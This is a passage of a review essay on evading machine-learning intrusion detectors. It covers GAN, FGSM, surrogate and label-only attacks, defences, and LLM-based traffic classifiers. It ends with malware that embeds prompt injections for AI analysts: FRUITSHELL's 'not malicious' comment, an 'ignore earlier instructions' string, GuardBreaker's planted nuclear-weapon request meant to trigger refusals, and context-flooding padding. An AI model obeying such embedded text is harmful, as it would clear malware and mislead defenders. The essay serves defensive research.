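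Intrusion detectors remain vulnerable to attacks that obey the constraints of network traffic. Alhajjar's group cites work by Sheatsley in which such attacks caused misclassification rates above 95%.

### A generative attack and a layered defence

In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) attacked seven conventional classifiers and tested their own defence. They used two artificial benchmarks, NSL-KDD (125,973 training and 22,544 test records) and UNSW-NB15 (175,341 training and 82,332 test records). NSL-KDD derives from traffic captured in 1998, which Merzouk considers too old to represent modern networks.

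The main attack used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator takes the changeable features of a malicious record, with random noise added, and outputs new values for them. A program combines these with the record's fixed features. The discriminator tries to distinguish the result from real benign traffic, and its classification counts as one of four votes. The other three come from conventional classifiers. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce records that look more benign.

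For comparison, they also used FGSM with gradients from a neural network, again altering only changeable features. This was a transfer attack for the other six classifiers.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks detected. It runs from 0 to 100 here, and higher is better.

| Detector | NSL-KDD, unaltered | GAN | FGSM | UNSW-NB15, unaltered | GAN | FGSM |
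|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0 | 64.1 | 78.8 | 57.7 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Bagging | 78.9 | 67.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Gradient boosting | 80.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.1 | 76.3 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Logistic regression | 76.7 | 59.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 77.8 | 57.3 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
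| Neural network | 78.9 | 71.5 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| Layered defence | 84.2 | 77.2 | 89.2 | 73.6 | 79.8 | 78.1 |

On NSL-KDD, the GAN attack did the most damage to the two linear classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. Nearest neighbours, which compares each record with similar ones from training, lost less than a point. On UNSW-NB15, no undefended detector lost more than four points, and some scored higher under attack. Perhaps some altered records were easier to recognise than the originals, or the altered test sets had a different mix of benign and malicious traffic, which also affects F1. According to the paper's text, the decision tree got worse on UNSW-NB15, but this contradicts the paper's table.

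The defence has two layers. In the first, seven classifiers pass their predictions to a logistic regression model, which combines them into one verdict. If the verdict is "malicious", the system raises an alert. If it is "benign", an autoencoder checks the record and can still raise an alert. Soltani and colleagues also used adversarial training, adding GAN and FGSM records to the first layer's training data.

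Adversarial training contributed most of the improvement. On NSL-KDD, the first layer alone detected 72.4% of attacks. Adding the autoencoder raised this to 77.8%, adding adversarial training instead raised it to 90.3%, and using both raised it to 93.0%. On UNSW-NB15, the autoencoder added only 0.2 percentage points with or without adversarial training.

The layered defence had the highest F1 score on NSL-KDD, but on UNSW-NB15 an undefended nearest-neighbours classifier beat it on unaltered records and under both attacks. The GAN trained against its own discriminator and three voting classifiers, and FGSM used a separate neural network, so neither attack was designed against the defence. An attacker who knew about the two layers could train the generator against both.

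Soltani and colleagues avoided some of the impossible changes that Merzouk found by leaving the fixed features alone. However, they report no test of whether the new values agreed with one another, and they did not turn the altered records back into packets. Their results therefore show weaknesses in the classifiers without establishing that an intruder could exploit them. A 2021 study by Han and colleagues, which Soltani and colleagues cite, offers better evidence of that. Han's group altered the traffic itself and evaded detection more than 97% of the time, in tests that included Kitsune, a well-known learned detector. Their defence reduced the evasion rate to 50%.

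### What an attacker can learn from the network

Unlike Google Cloud Vision, which returned a score for every picture, an intrusion detector reports to the defender's security staff, so the attacker usually sees no score and often no verdict. If the detector can block traffic, the attacker may notice a failed connection, but a firewall or an overloaded server could also have caused it. If the detector only raises alerts, the attacker can't tell whether a successful connection evaded detection, because an analyst may already be looking at it.

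Probing also risks detection. If each probe independently has a 10% chance of raising an alert, the chance of sending 50 probes without raising an alert is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The label-only attacks on image classifiers needed hundreds of queries or more, and a real filter would have flagged many of them.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi compared attacks that need different kinds of feedback. They trained four detectors on CICIDS2017, a dataset of about 2.8 million flows with 78 features each. For FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), they computed changes on a surrogate neural network and transferred them to the detectors. They also ran HopSkipJumpAttack, which uses only a detector's labels, and ZOO, which uses its scores. After each attack, they corrected negative values, values outside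 the training range, broken relations between features and impossible combinations of TCP flags.

The table gives the attack success rates with a budget of 0.03, counting any correct verdict that became wrong as a success.

| Detector | FGSM, transferred | PGD, transferred | Label-only | Score-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 19.5% | 19.5% | 18.2% | 4.8% |
| Logistic regression | 23.8% | 22.3% | 6.6% | 0% |
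| Neural network | 28.7% | 64.4% | 7.3% | not tested |
| Convolutional network | 26.8% | 18.5% | 15.4% | not tested |

Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi conclude that detectors that look extremely weak in white-box tests are more robust under realistic conditions. Their conclusion is plausible, but their experiment tests it poorly. The PGD attack was itself a transfer attack, and it worked best on the neural network because the surrogate was also a neural network. The label-only and score-based attacks ran for only ten rounds, and the score-based attack probed just four features per round. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi acknowledge that these limits may understate what an attacker with more queries could do.

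Their success rates also include benign flows that the detector switched to labeling as attacks, which doesn't help an intruder trying to hide. The rate at which it switched from labeling malicious flows as attacks to labeling them as benign could be higher or lower.

They describe the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, as the most robust detector, but the label-only attack succeeded against it more often than against any other. A random forest has no useful gradient, so its resistance to gradient attacks may be misleading, just as hidden gradients misled designers of image defences.

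An attacker can avoid probing the target detector by building adversarial examples against a surrogate, provided the surrogate resembles the target. Merzouk tested this on detectors trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct verdicts. On UNSW-NB15, iterated FGSM examples made against a detector trained with the DQN algorithm caused other DQN detectors to miss 84% of attacks, while detectors trained with a different algorithm, A2C, missed only 1%. The difference was smaller on NSL-KDD, at 63% against 39%. Merzouk therefore considers a detector's training algorithm sensitive information, since knowing it helps an attacker.

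The surrogate's training traffic may matter too. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi tested their CICIDS2017 detectors on one day of traffic from CICIDS2018, a later dataset. The transferred attacks had almost no effect on the random forest, which they take as a sign that adversarial examples do not carry over easily to different traffic. But the random forest's accuracy before any attack was only 72.0%, slightly worse than that of a detector that never raised an alert, since about 72.6% of the flows were benign. The random forest may have been labelling almost everything benign, leaving the attacker little to gain. Logistic regression's accuracy was 8.0% and the convolutional network's was 3.6%, so moving a detector to a different network can evidently reduce its accuracy more than an adversarial attack does.

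### A million flows and a hundred attacks

Most traffic on a working network is harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alerts. Suppose a detector inspects a million flows, of which 100 are malicious. It detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of benign flows:

true alerts = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, or about 1%, point to a real attack. If an analyst spends five minutes on each, checking them all takes about 840 hours.

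Accuracy hides this problem because a detector that never raised an alert would classify about 99.99% of flows correctly, compared with about 99% for this one. Test sets with many attacks also hide it. On a day like the one from CICIDS2018, where about 27% of flows were malicious, 97% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

Suppose that an attacker's changes reduce the detection rate to 50%. The detector raises 50 true alerts instead of 99, and the total falls from 10,098 to 10,049. Nobody is likely to notice a drop of half a percent, so the alert count gives almost no warning that an evasion attack is under way.

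A defence can restore the detection rate and still leave analysts worse off if it raises more false alarms. In the last row of the table, a second layer flags 5% of the benign flows that the first layer passed.

| Situation | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts per real attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 102 |
| Evasion, no defence | 50% | 1% | 50 | 9,999 | 201 |
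| Defence that doubles false alarms | 99% | 2% | 99 | 19,998 | 203 |
| Defence with a second layer | 99% | 5.95% | 99 | 59,494 | 602 |

The defence that doubles false alarms detects 49 more attacks under evasion than the undefended detector, but it also raises 9,999 more false alerts, or 204 for each extra attack detected. That may be worthwhile if a missed attack could shut down a hospital, but only if someone has time to read the alerts.

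False alarms also help an attacker who probes, because a few alerts from probes are easy to miss among 10,000 others unless the defender groups alerts by source. Attackers could also cause false alarms on purpose by making benign traffic look malicious, which Merzouk suggests as a subject for future research.

### What defences cost

Soltani and colleagues set the autoencoder's alert threshold at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on validation data, so 5% of those records exceed it. If the validation records are benign, the last row of the table shows roughly how this layer would behave on a real network.

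The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but its other figures imply a minimum. On unaltered UNSW-NB15 records, the defence detected about 99% of attacks and had an accuracy of 77.7%. It therefore misclassified 22.3% of all records, and missed attacks can account for at most one percentage point of that. If both figures come from the same version of the system, false alarms made up at least 21% of all records, and the rate among benign records was higher. At 21%, a million mostly benign flows would produce about 210,000 false alerts.

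Thompson and Suomalainen (2025), in *GAOR*, report that making detectors more robust reduces their accuracy. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, combines and mutates candidate solutions, to generate adversarial training examples for two tree-based detectors, a random forest and XGBoost. In the simpler of two attacks, this training lowered the random forest's accuracy from 100% to 60% and XGBoost's from 100% to 40%. In the more sophisticated attack, it lowered the random forest's accuracy from 40% to 20% but raised XGBoost's from 80% to 100%.

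These figures describe accuracy on adversarial examples, so they do not show whether adversarial training made the detectors less accurate on ordinary traffic. They suggest that the training often failed to make the detectors more robust. Every figure is also a multiple of 20%, as would be expected from a test with only five examples. To measure any loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic, researchers would need to compare the same detector's false alarms and missed attacks on that traffic with and without the training.

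Merzouk proposes adversarial purification as an alternative to adversarial training. The method uses a diffusion model, which is a generative model trained to remove noise. It adds random noise to each record to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses the model to reconstruct a clean version for the detector. This works with an existing detector and needs no adversarial examples for training. But too little noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, and too much destroys the information the detector needs. The best amount depends on the size of the attacker's changes, which a defender does not know in advance.

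How a defender combines detectors also affects evasion and false alarms. Suppose two detectors each have a 99% detection rate, a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors. If either can raise an alert, as in Soltani's design, they produce 19,898 false alerts in the million flows, and an attacker has to evade both. If both must agree, they still detect 98 of the 100 attacks with only about 100 false alerts, but an attacker needs to evade just one. In practice, detectors trained on the same traffic tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring agreement would remove fewer false alerts, and an attacker who evades one detector may also evade the other.

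## The same altered traffic against language models and conventional classifiers

Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, altered network traffic records from five public datasets and gave them to seven language models and two conventional classifiers. The language models were open models from the Qwen, Phi, LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families, with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. Li did not test large commercial models. The conventional classifiers were LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and a small neural network.

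### How a traffic record becomes a prompt

LightGBM takes a record as a row of numbers. For a language model, a program inserts those numbers into a text template. Li's template for NSL-KDD lists five possible labels (normal, denial of service, probing, credential access and exploitation), then describes the flow in short phrases that give details such as the protocol, the duration and the bytes sent in each direction. The model outputs a label, always using the most probable token rather than sampling at random. The attacker can change values in the record but not the wording around them, so these tests do not involve prompt injection.

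General language models classify network traffic poorly without further training. Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *From Flows to Words*, tested such models on the UNSW-NB15 dataset. Models given only a minimal prompt often returned the same verdict for every flow. Instructions helped, as did precomputed warning flags, such as one showing that one side sent far more data than the other. With both, a model with 7 billion parameters reached an F1 score of about 0.78 (out of 1) on 200 flows. Scores fell when the researchers tested more flows, and conventional classifiers were faster and more stable.

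Rehman and colleagues also forced the model to answer in a fixed format, so that a program could read every answer. Li instead counted every answer that matched no label as an error. A conventional classifier cannot make this kind of error, and Li does not report how often the language models made it.

It is also unclear which of Li's models had extra training on traffic. Li describes LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B as general models used without such training, yet both have an F1 score of 0.99 on HIKARI-2021, which would be remarkable for prompting alone. In a later test, Li refers to LLaMA3-8B as if it had been trained on the prompt format.

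### Which features the attacker may change

Li divides the features of each dataset into three groups:

- Directly controllable features depend only on the attacker's own machine, such as the number of bytes and packets it sends.
- Indirectly controllable features summarise behaviour over time, such as connection rates, and an attacker can shift them only through sustained changes.
- Uncontrollable features depend on the other machine or the network, such as the number of bytes the server returns.

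The attack changes only directly controllable features, which are 14 of the 25 in CIC-IDS-2018 and 27 of the 83 in RT-IoT2022. Li scaled each feature so that its values in the training data run from 0 to 1, and tested perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.50. Even the smallest budget can nearly double a typical value when a feature's range is wide. For example, if the largest number of bytes sent in the training data is 100,000, a budget of 0.01 allows a change of 1,000 bytes, so a flow that sent 1,024 bytes could appear to have sent anything from 24 to 2,024.

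Keeping the other features fixed prevents the attack from rewriting the server's replies, but it still allows impossible records, such as ones with fractional packet counts. Li worked entirely in feature space and did not replay any altered traffic, so nobody knows whether the altered attacks would still work. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) provides stronger evidence that conventional detectors can be evaded, because its attack altered the packets themselves and evaded six detectors more than 96% of the time.

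To create the altered records, Li trained a surrogate with XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, on the same data as the targets. The attacker never queried the targets. Li searched for changes that fooled the surrogate using projected gradient descent (PGD) with estimated slopes, natural evolution strategies (NES), and a greedy search that changes one feature at a time.

### Results on five datasets

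Li defines the attack success rate as the share of correctly classified records that received a different label after the change. The table shows the averages for PGD over all budgets. Li excluded language models that classified unaltered records too poorly, which left four to seven per dataset.

| Dataset | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.286 | 0.320 | 0.009 |
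| UNSW-NB15 | 0.293 | 0.327 | 0.064 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.691 | 0.478 | 0.222 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.540 | 0.075 | 0.014 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.308 | 0.441 | 0.039 |

The language models did much worse than LightGBM on RT-IoT2022 and somewhat worse on CIC-IDS-2018. LightGBM did worse on HIKARI-2021, and the two were close on the other datasets.

Li also reports that language models were more vulnerable than the average of the two conventional classifiers on all five datasets. This result depends on including the neural network, which the attack rarely fooled, probably because Li had prepared the attack on decision trees. On HIKARI-2021, LightGBM's 0.441 and the neural network's 0.039 average 0.240, which is below the language models' 0.308. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi instead used a neural surrogate, and its PGD examples worked best against a neural network. Li acknowledges the problem and treats the comparison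 with LightGBM as the main one.

The p-value of 0.031 reported for the pooled result adds little. Li used a one-sided signed-rank test on the five differences between the averages, all of which were positive. If language models and conventional classifiers were equally vulnerable, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the probability of all five being positive would be (1/2)^5 = 1/32, or 0.031. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with five datasets, and it would be the same however large or small the differences were. The same test on the LightGBM column alone gives a p-value of about 0.4.

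Comparing language models with LightGBM has the opposite bias, because LightGBM closely resembles the XGBoost surrogate and the attacker's changes therefore suit it better. LightGBM and the surrogate gave the same label to 98% of the CIC-IDS-2018 records, whereas the language models and the surrogate agreed on only 25% to 68% of records across the datasets. Li repeated some of the attacks with a neural surrogate and a linear one, and they fooled language models about as often, with averages of 0.496 and 0.505 compared with 0.501 for XGBoost. But Li tried these two surrogates only on language models, and a balanced comparison would use every surrogate against every target.

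The ranking also changes with the attack method. The next table averages Li's results for individual language models under the other two methods.

| Dataset | Greedy, language models | Greedy, LightGBM | NES, language models | NES, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.113 | 0.202 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.027 | 0.095 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.378 | 0.631 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
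| HIKARI-2021 | 0.027 | 0.189 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Under the greedy attack, LightGBM had the higher rate on every dataset, though the difference on RT-IoT2022 was negligible. Under NES, it did worse on three of the five. The headline finding for RT-IoT2022 is that language models are 7.2 times as vulnerable as LightGBM, but the ratio falls to about 2.6 with NES. If an attacker could choose the best method for each target, LightGBM would be easier to fool on three datasets and language models on two.

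### When a wrong label still raises an alert

Li's success rate includes errors that would not help an intruder. If a language model starts to label a flood of requests as "probing" instead of "denial of service", the attack counts as a success, but the detector would probably still raise an alert. It also counts as a success if the model starts to label a normal flow as an attack.

For the language models, Li also gives rates for malicious records only. These range from 0.39 on NSL-KDD to 0.78 on CIC-IDS-2018, but they still include switches from one attack label to another. The paper does not give the share of malicious records relabelled as normal, which is the figure an intruder would care about.

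This difference in counting may matter a great deal. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested detectors that label traffic only as benign or attack, using a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. Zaro set every detector's threshold to flag about 1% of benign flows, rounded packet counts to whole numbers and kept each minimum, average and maximum in the right order. Under the strongest attack with a budget of up to 0.2, a random forest and XGBoost still detected about 99.7% of malicious flows. An exact search for the best possible evasion confirmed the result for these tree-based detectors. Li's PGD attack, by comparison, changed LightGBM's label for nearly half of the records in CIC-IDS-2018.

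The two studies used different data, and their budgets are not equivalent. Zaro measured changes on a logarithmic scale, where a budget of 0.2 lets an attacker roughly double a typical feature. On Li's scale, a budget of 0.01 can roughly double a small value. Still, an intruder gains much less from a detector that confuses one kind of attack with another than from one that misses attacks altogether.

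### Random changes as a control

The attack's success rate against the language models depended little on the size of the change. Raising the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.50 increased the success rate only from 0.466 to 0.583 on RT-IoT2022 and from 0.274 to 0.289 on NSL-KDD. If the attack worked by pushing records towards a decision boundary, a budget fifty times larger should have helped more, so the models may instead be unstable when the numbers in a prompt change.

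One way to check this is to make random changes of the same size. Li did so only in a small test with one language model (LLaMA3-8B), two datasets and a budget of 0.15. On RT-IoT2022, the changes prepared on the surrogate had a success rate of 0.607, compared with 0.452 for random ones. On HIKARI-2021, the rates were 0.126 and 0.089. Random changes were therefore more than 70% as successful as prepared ones on both datasets. When Li wrote the same records in JSON, random changes worked slightly better than prepared ones on RT-IoT2022 and clearly better on HIKARI-2021.

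Li concludes from the first format that the surrogate finds features the language model also relies on. The gap between 0.607 and 0.452 supports this, but also suggests that most of the errors did not require a surrogate. The HIKARI-2021 figure of 0.126 is also puzzling, because the same model averages 0.458 in the main results.

The way Li estimated slopes may have made the PGD attack partly random. A decision-tree model's score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. Li measured each slope with a step of 0.001, which usually crosses no threshold and so gives a slope of zero. PGD then leaves the feature at its starting point, which Li's attack picked at random within the budget. Many of these random changes would not affect LightGBM's score because they cross no threshold, but they would still change the numbers in a language model's input. This could explain much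 of the gap on RT-IoT2022, but Li did not test random changes on LightGBM.

Li suggests two other reasons why language models might be sensitive. A small numerical change can alter several tokens at once, and the model's attention mechanism, which relates every token to the others, can spread the effect across the whole record. Testing this would require the same kind of network taking numbers instead of text as input. Zaro's study included roughly such a detector, the FT-Transformer, which uses the neural-network design behind language models but reads numerical features directly. It still detected about 95% of malicious flows under the strongest attack. This suggests that the design need not make a detector fragile, though Zaro did not compare it with a version that reads text.

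Instability still helps an attacker, who could make arbitrary changes without training a surrogate model. But the attacker would have little control over the new label and could not tell whether it was "normal" or the name of another attack.

### Tests that favour the language model

A different attack can reverse the ranking. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a small language model they fine-tuned to label flows as benign or malicious. RoBERTa read each record as a list of feature names and values.

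Their attack moved each malicious record part of the way towards the average benign record μ:

x' = (1 − ε)x + εμ

Here ε is the fraction of the distance a malicious flow is moved toward the benign average, not a limit on the change to each feature. If a malicious flow has 10 packets and the average benign flow has 50, then ε = 0.2 changes the count to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18. The attack needs no surrogate model, so both detectors received the same altered records and neither was disadvantaged by resembling a surrogate.

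| Fraction of the distance, ε | XGBoost, F1 | RoBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 0.2 | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| 0.4 | 0.820 | 0.888 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.945 |
| 0.7 | 0.655 | 0.925 |

At ε = 0.2, XGBoost missed 55% of the attacks. Its detection rate then partly recovered as the records moved closer to benign traffic, probably because different trees have thresholds at different points along the way. RoBERTa's false-alarm rate was 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for XGBoost, so its better scores did not come from flagging everything.

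The result comes from one dataset, UNSW-NB15, and a single training run of RoBERTa. The attack kept only six of the 29 features fixed, mostly codes such as the protocol, so it could apparently also change features that depend on the server. It also moved every record towards the same point. Atif and Ali expect that an attacker who moved each record towards a similar benign flow would be harder to resist, and they do not assume RoBERTa would still do better than the other models.

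The language model did much worse than XGBoost on traffic from another network. When the researchers trained both detectors on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on CIC-IDS-2018, each detected 87% of attacks, but RoBERTa also flagged 78% of benign flows, compared with 27% for XGBoost. When they swapped the training and test datasets, neither detector did better than chance. A company that chose RoBERTa for its resistance to this attack might therefore find it useless on the company's own network.

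The robustness ranking of conventional detectors also varies between studies. Zaro's random forest was among the most robust, but in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 27% at a budget of 0.01, while a convolutional network kept 96%. The data, attack and scale evidently matter at least as much as whether the detector is a language model or a conventional classifier.

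### Models that read raw traffic

Traffic transformers use the same network design as language models but learn from packet bytes, so they don't need a written description of a flow. Developers first train them on large amounts of traffic, then adapt them to a task such as identifying applications from encrypted connections. According to *PERO* (2026), the early model ET-BERT was more than 97% accurate across seven tasks. Later models include generative ones such as TrafficGPT.

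*Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) tested ET-BERT and three other traffic models on altered bytes. Changing the bytes that mattered most to a model did more damage than changing random ones, as expected when an attack exploits what the model has learned. After training on altered samples, all four models kept an F1 score above 0.84. The experiment did not include LightGBM or a language model that reads text.

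High scores on traffic benchmarks can also be misleading. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that such models exploit accidental patterns in how researchers built or divided a dataset. Atif and Ali found a likely example in UNSW-NB15, where different machines had generated the benign and malicious traffic. A packet's time-to-live value partly reveals which machine sent it, so a detector can learn to recognise the machine instead of the attack. When they removed this and other suspicious features, XGBoost's F1 score barely changed on the same network. On the other network it was 0.81, compared with 0.05 when they removed only time-to-live. A detector that relies on such a clue can appear robust to an attack that leaves the clue unchanged.

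### Training language models to tolerate noise

Defences that work for conventional classifiers do not necessarily work for language models. Li tried rounding the features, which erases small changes before the detector processes them. On RT-IoT2022, this cut the attack success rate against LightGBM by 60%, from 0.148 to 0.059, but against the language model Gemma2-9B by only about 7%. On HIKARI-2021, it made attacks on LLaMA3-8B more successful. Adversarial training reduced successful attacks on LightGBM by at least 97% on both datasets without lowering its F1 score, although Li tested it only against the kind of attack used in training.

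In a companion paper, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) trained language models on records with random noise added to the directly controllable features. The detector then classifies many noisy copies of each record and returns the most common label. If that label wins a share p of the noisy copies, which must be more than half, no change to those features shorter than

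R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, R is about 0.32. Changing all 14 controllable features in CIC-IDS-2018 by 0.05 gives a total length of 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.19, so the guarantee covers that attack.

Before noise training, the two language models gave a correct answer with a guarantee of at least 0.05 for 14% to 57% of the records in CIC-IDS-2018 and HIKARI-2021. XGBoost and LightGBM, also without noise training, did so for 37% to 80%, and both beat both language models on each dataset. This supports the suspicion that ordinary language-model detectors are unusually sensitive to random changes. Noise training raised the language models' share to between 68% and 100%. On RT-IoT2022, the same training left their shares at 4% and 10%, but doubling the number of noisy copies in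 training raised them to 76% and 69%.

Noise-trained models also appear to resist transferred attacks better. Based on figures in the companion paper, these attacks succeeded about 16% to 19% of the time on CIC-IDS-2018 and 4% to 5% on HIKARI-2021, even before the vote over noisy copies. The average success rates in Li's first paper were 69% and 31%, though the tests used different samples and budgets. The high error rates of ordinary language models are therefore due at least partly to how they were trained. However, the guarantee covers only changes to the chosen features and requires 220 predictions per record.

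Giving a language model more information also creates new ways to attack it. Some detectors look up similar traffic or reference notes in a database and add them to the prompt, so an attacker who can write to that database can mislead the model. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) tested this with false entries. As their share rose from 1% to 30%, the undefended detector's F1 score fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Compared with the undefended detector, the one with the full defence scored about the same at 1% and slightly worse at 5% and above.

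### Speed and use in practice

Few organisations seem to use language models to classify network flows, though none of these sources includes a count of deployments. Li describes production use as limited and gives Microsoft Copilot for Security as an example of a commercial product that already processes network data. That example does not show that language models replace the detector that checks every flow. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, describes efforts to reduce the heavy computation and delay that hinder practical use.

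Speed is a serious obstacle for language models. In Atif and Ali's tests, XGBoost processed about 5,800 times as many flows per second as RoBERTa, which is far smaller than the models Li tested.

A company could instead run a fast conventional detector on all traffic and have a language model examine only its alerts. In the earlier example of a million flows, this would leave about 10,000 records, which a model that handles 100 per second could process in under two minutes. The language model might dismiss many of the false alarms, but an attacker would still only need to evade the conventional detector.

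## Malware that carries messages for AI analysts

A language model that examines suspicious files has to read text that an attacker may have written. Since 2025, some malware authors have exploited this by adding sentences meant to make the model classify the file as harmless or stop examining it.

### How a file becomes a prompt

Program files are often too large for a language model to read in full. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026) mentions programs larger than 40 GB and malware authors who pad their files to slow inspection. Security teams therefore use ordinary software to extract evidence from the file, then give the model that evidence.

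*MARS* (Choi, 2026) describes a system of this kind for Windows and Linux programs. Without running the file, the system collects its structure, the operating-system functions it can call, readable text such as web addresses and commands, and matches with existing detection rules. The language model then labels the file "benign", "suspicious", "malicious" or "unknown", with a confidence figure and a short justification.

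Analysts call the readable text in a file "strings". The file's author can put anything there, including sentences that the program never uses. Since the model receives data and instructions together, it may treat such a sentence as an instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, where the malware is the document that carries the instruction.

Having a person check the model's verdict is not a reliable safeguard. Help Net Security cites a study in which security professionals who used generative AI did no better than beginners without it, and had trouble catching the tool's mistakes.

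### FRUITSHELL and its imitators

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examines four malware families that carry messages for AI tools: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Fetterman works for Talos, Cisco's threat research group, which collected 84 samples of these families from January 2025 to July 2026.

FRUITSHELL, the earliest, is a short script in PowerShell, a command language for Windows. It connects the victim's computer to the attacker's so the attacker can send it commands. A two-line comment at the top, addressed to AI tools, states that they need not analyse the file, and that the script "is not malicious" and only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code for doing so. PowerShell skips comments, so this one can only affect someone or something that reads the script.

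In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, a public file-scanning service, Talos found the same comment word for word in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Their writers had copied only the comment, not FRUITSHELL itself, and the scripts ranged from simple to advanced. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text, possibly the same one, to an instructor who teaches people to simulate attacks.

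The copying does not show that the comment works, because it takes almost no effort to add and an attacker might include it even with little hope of success. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, and Fetterman calls the effect inconsistent. A different model, prompt or way of extracting the text could change that rate considerably.

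Cisco sells security products, and Talos found the samples with its own tool, CAIRN, which *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes as a toolkit for tracking AI-related malware. Talos's advice to keep AI in malware analysis but build it more carefully also suits Cisco's business. However, Talos calls the technique inconsistent, which a vendor trying to exaggerate the threat would be unlikely to do. Outsiders can also check part of the evidence, because the FRUITSHELL script is public and Google's threat intelligence group has reported it in use.

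The 84 samples are weak evidence of how common the technique is. CAIRN searches file metadata for signs such as embedded prompts, so it is more likely to find an obvious message than a subtle one. The commercial phishing detector's sample had a similar bias. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, found only 12 of 405 AI-linked malware samples on computers in real use. That count covers all AI-linked malware, including malware with no message for analysts.

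Check Point, also a security vendor, had described a separate case in June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) analyses an apparently unfinished program that contains an instruction to disregard earlier instructions, and shows that this instruction failed against some language models. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls this the first documented case, although Talos dates the first FRUITSHELL sample to several months earlier.

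### Messages meant to stop the analysis

A message can also help an attacker by preventing the model from giving any verdict. In August 2026, the Slovak security company ESET reported a script from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that attacks targets in Ukraine. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), the script contained a comment asking for help with making a nuclear weapon. The attackers wanted the model's safety training to make it refuse the request and stop examining the script. ESET calls this technique GuardBreaker (ESET, *GuardBreaker*, 2026).

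The effect of a refusal depends on the software around the model. If the software treats a missing answer as "nothing found", the script gets through. If it treats the missing answer as a failed check, it can send the script to another detector or a person. Help Net Security does not name any product that the comment defeated, so the case is evidence of what the attackers intended, but not of how well the method works.

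ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* describes related cases in public collections of software packages. One package repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious code. This could fill the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, and leave no room for the code. Another package placed fake system instructions and text likely to trigger a refusal before its malicious code.

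### How this differs from evading a malware classifier

To evade a conventional malware classifier, an attacker has to find out which changes will lower its score. That can require gradients, returned scores, a surrogate model or, as with Cylance, a close study of the product. FRUITSHELL's author needed only to guess that a language model might read the file. The message can be placed in a comment or in unused data, so it doesn't interfere with the malware's operation. However, an attacker who uses a fixed comment usually never learns whether it affected a verdict.

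The message must also be readable, whereas altered bytes that fool a conventional classifier may mean nothing to a person. Fetterman argues that the text is always detectable because it must always be plain. A scanner can find a comment that attackers copy word for word, but a new wording is harder to recognise, and a false description may contain no instruction. Similarly, Sultana's group found that a simple detector caught the instructions injected into spam and comments but missed nearly all the rewritten texts.

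### A test with false descriptions

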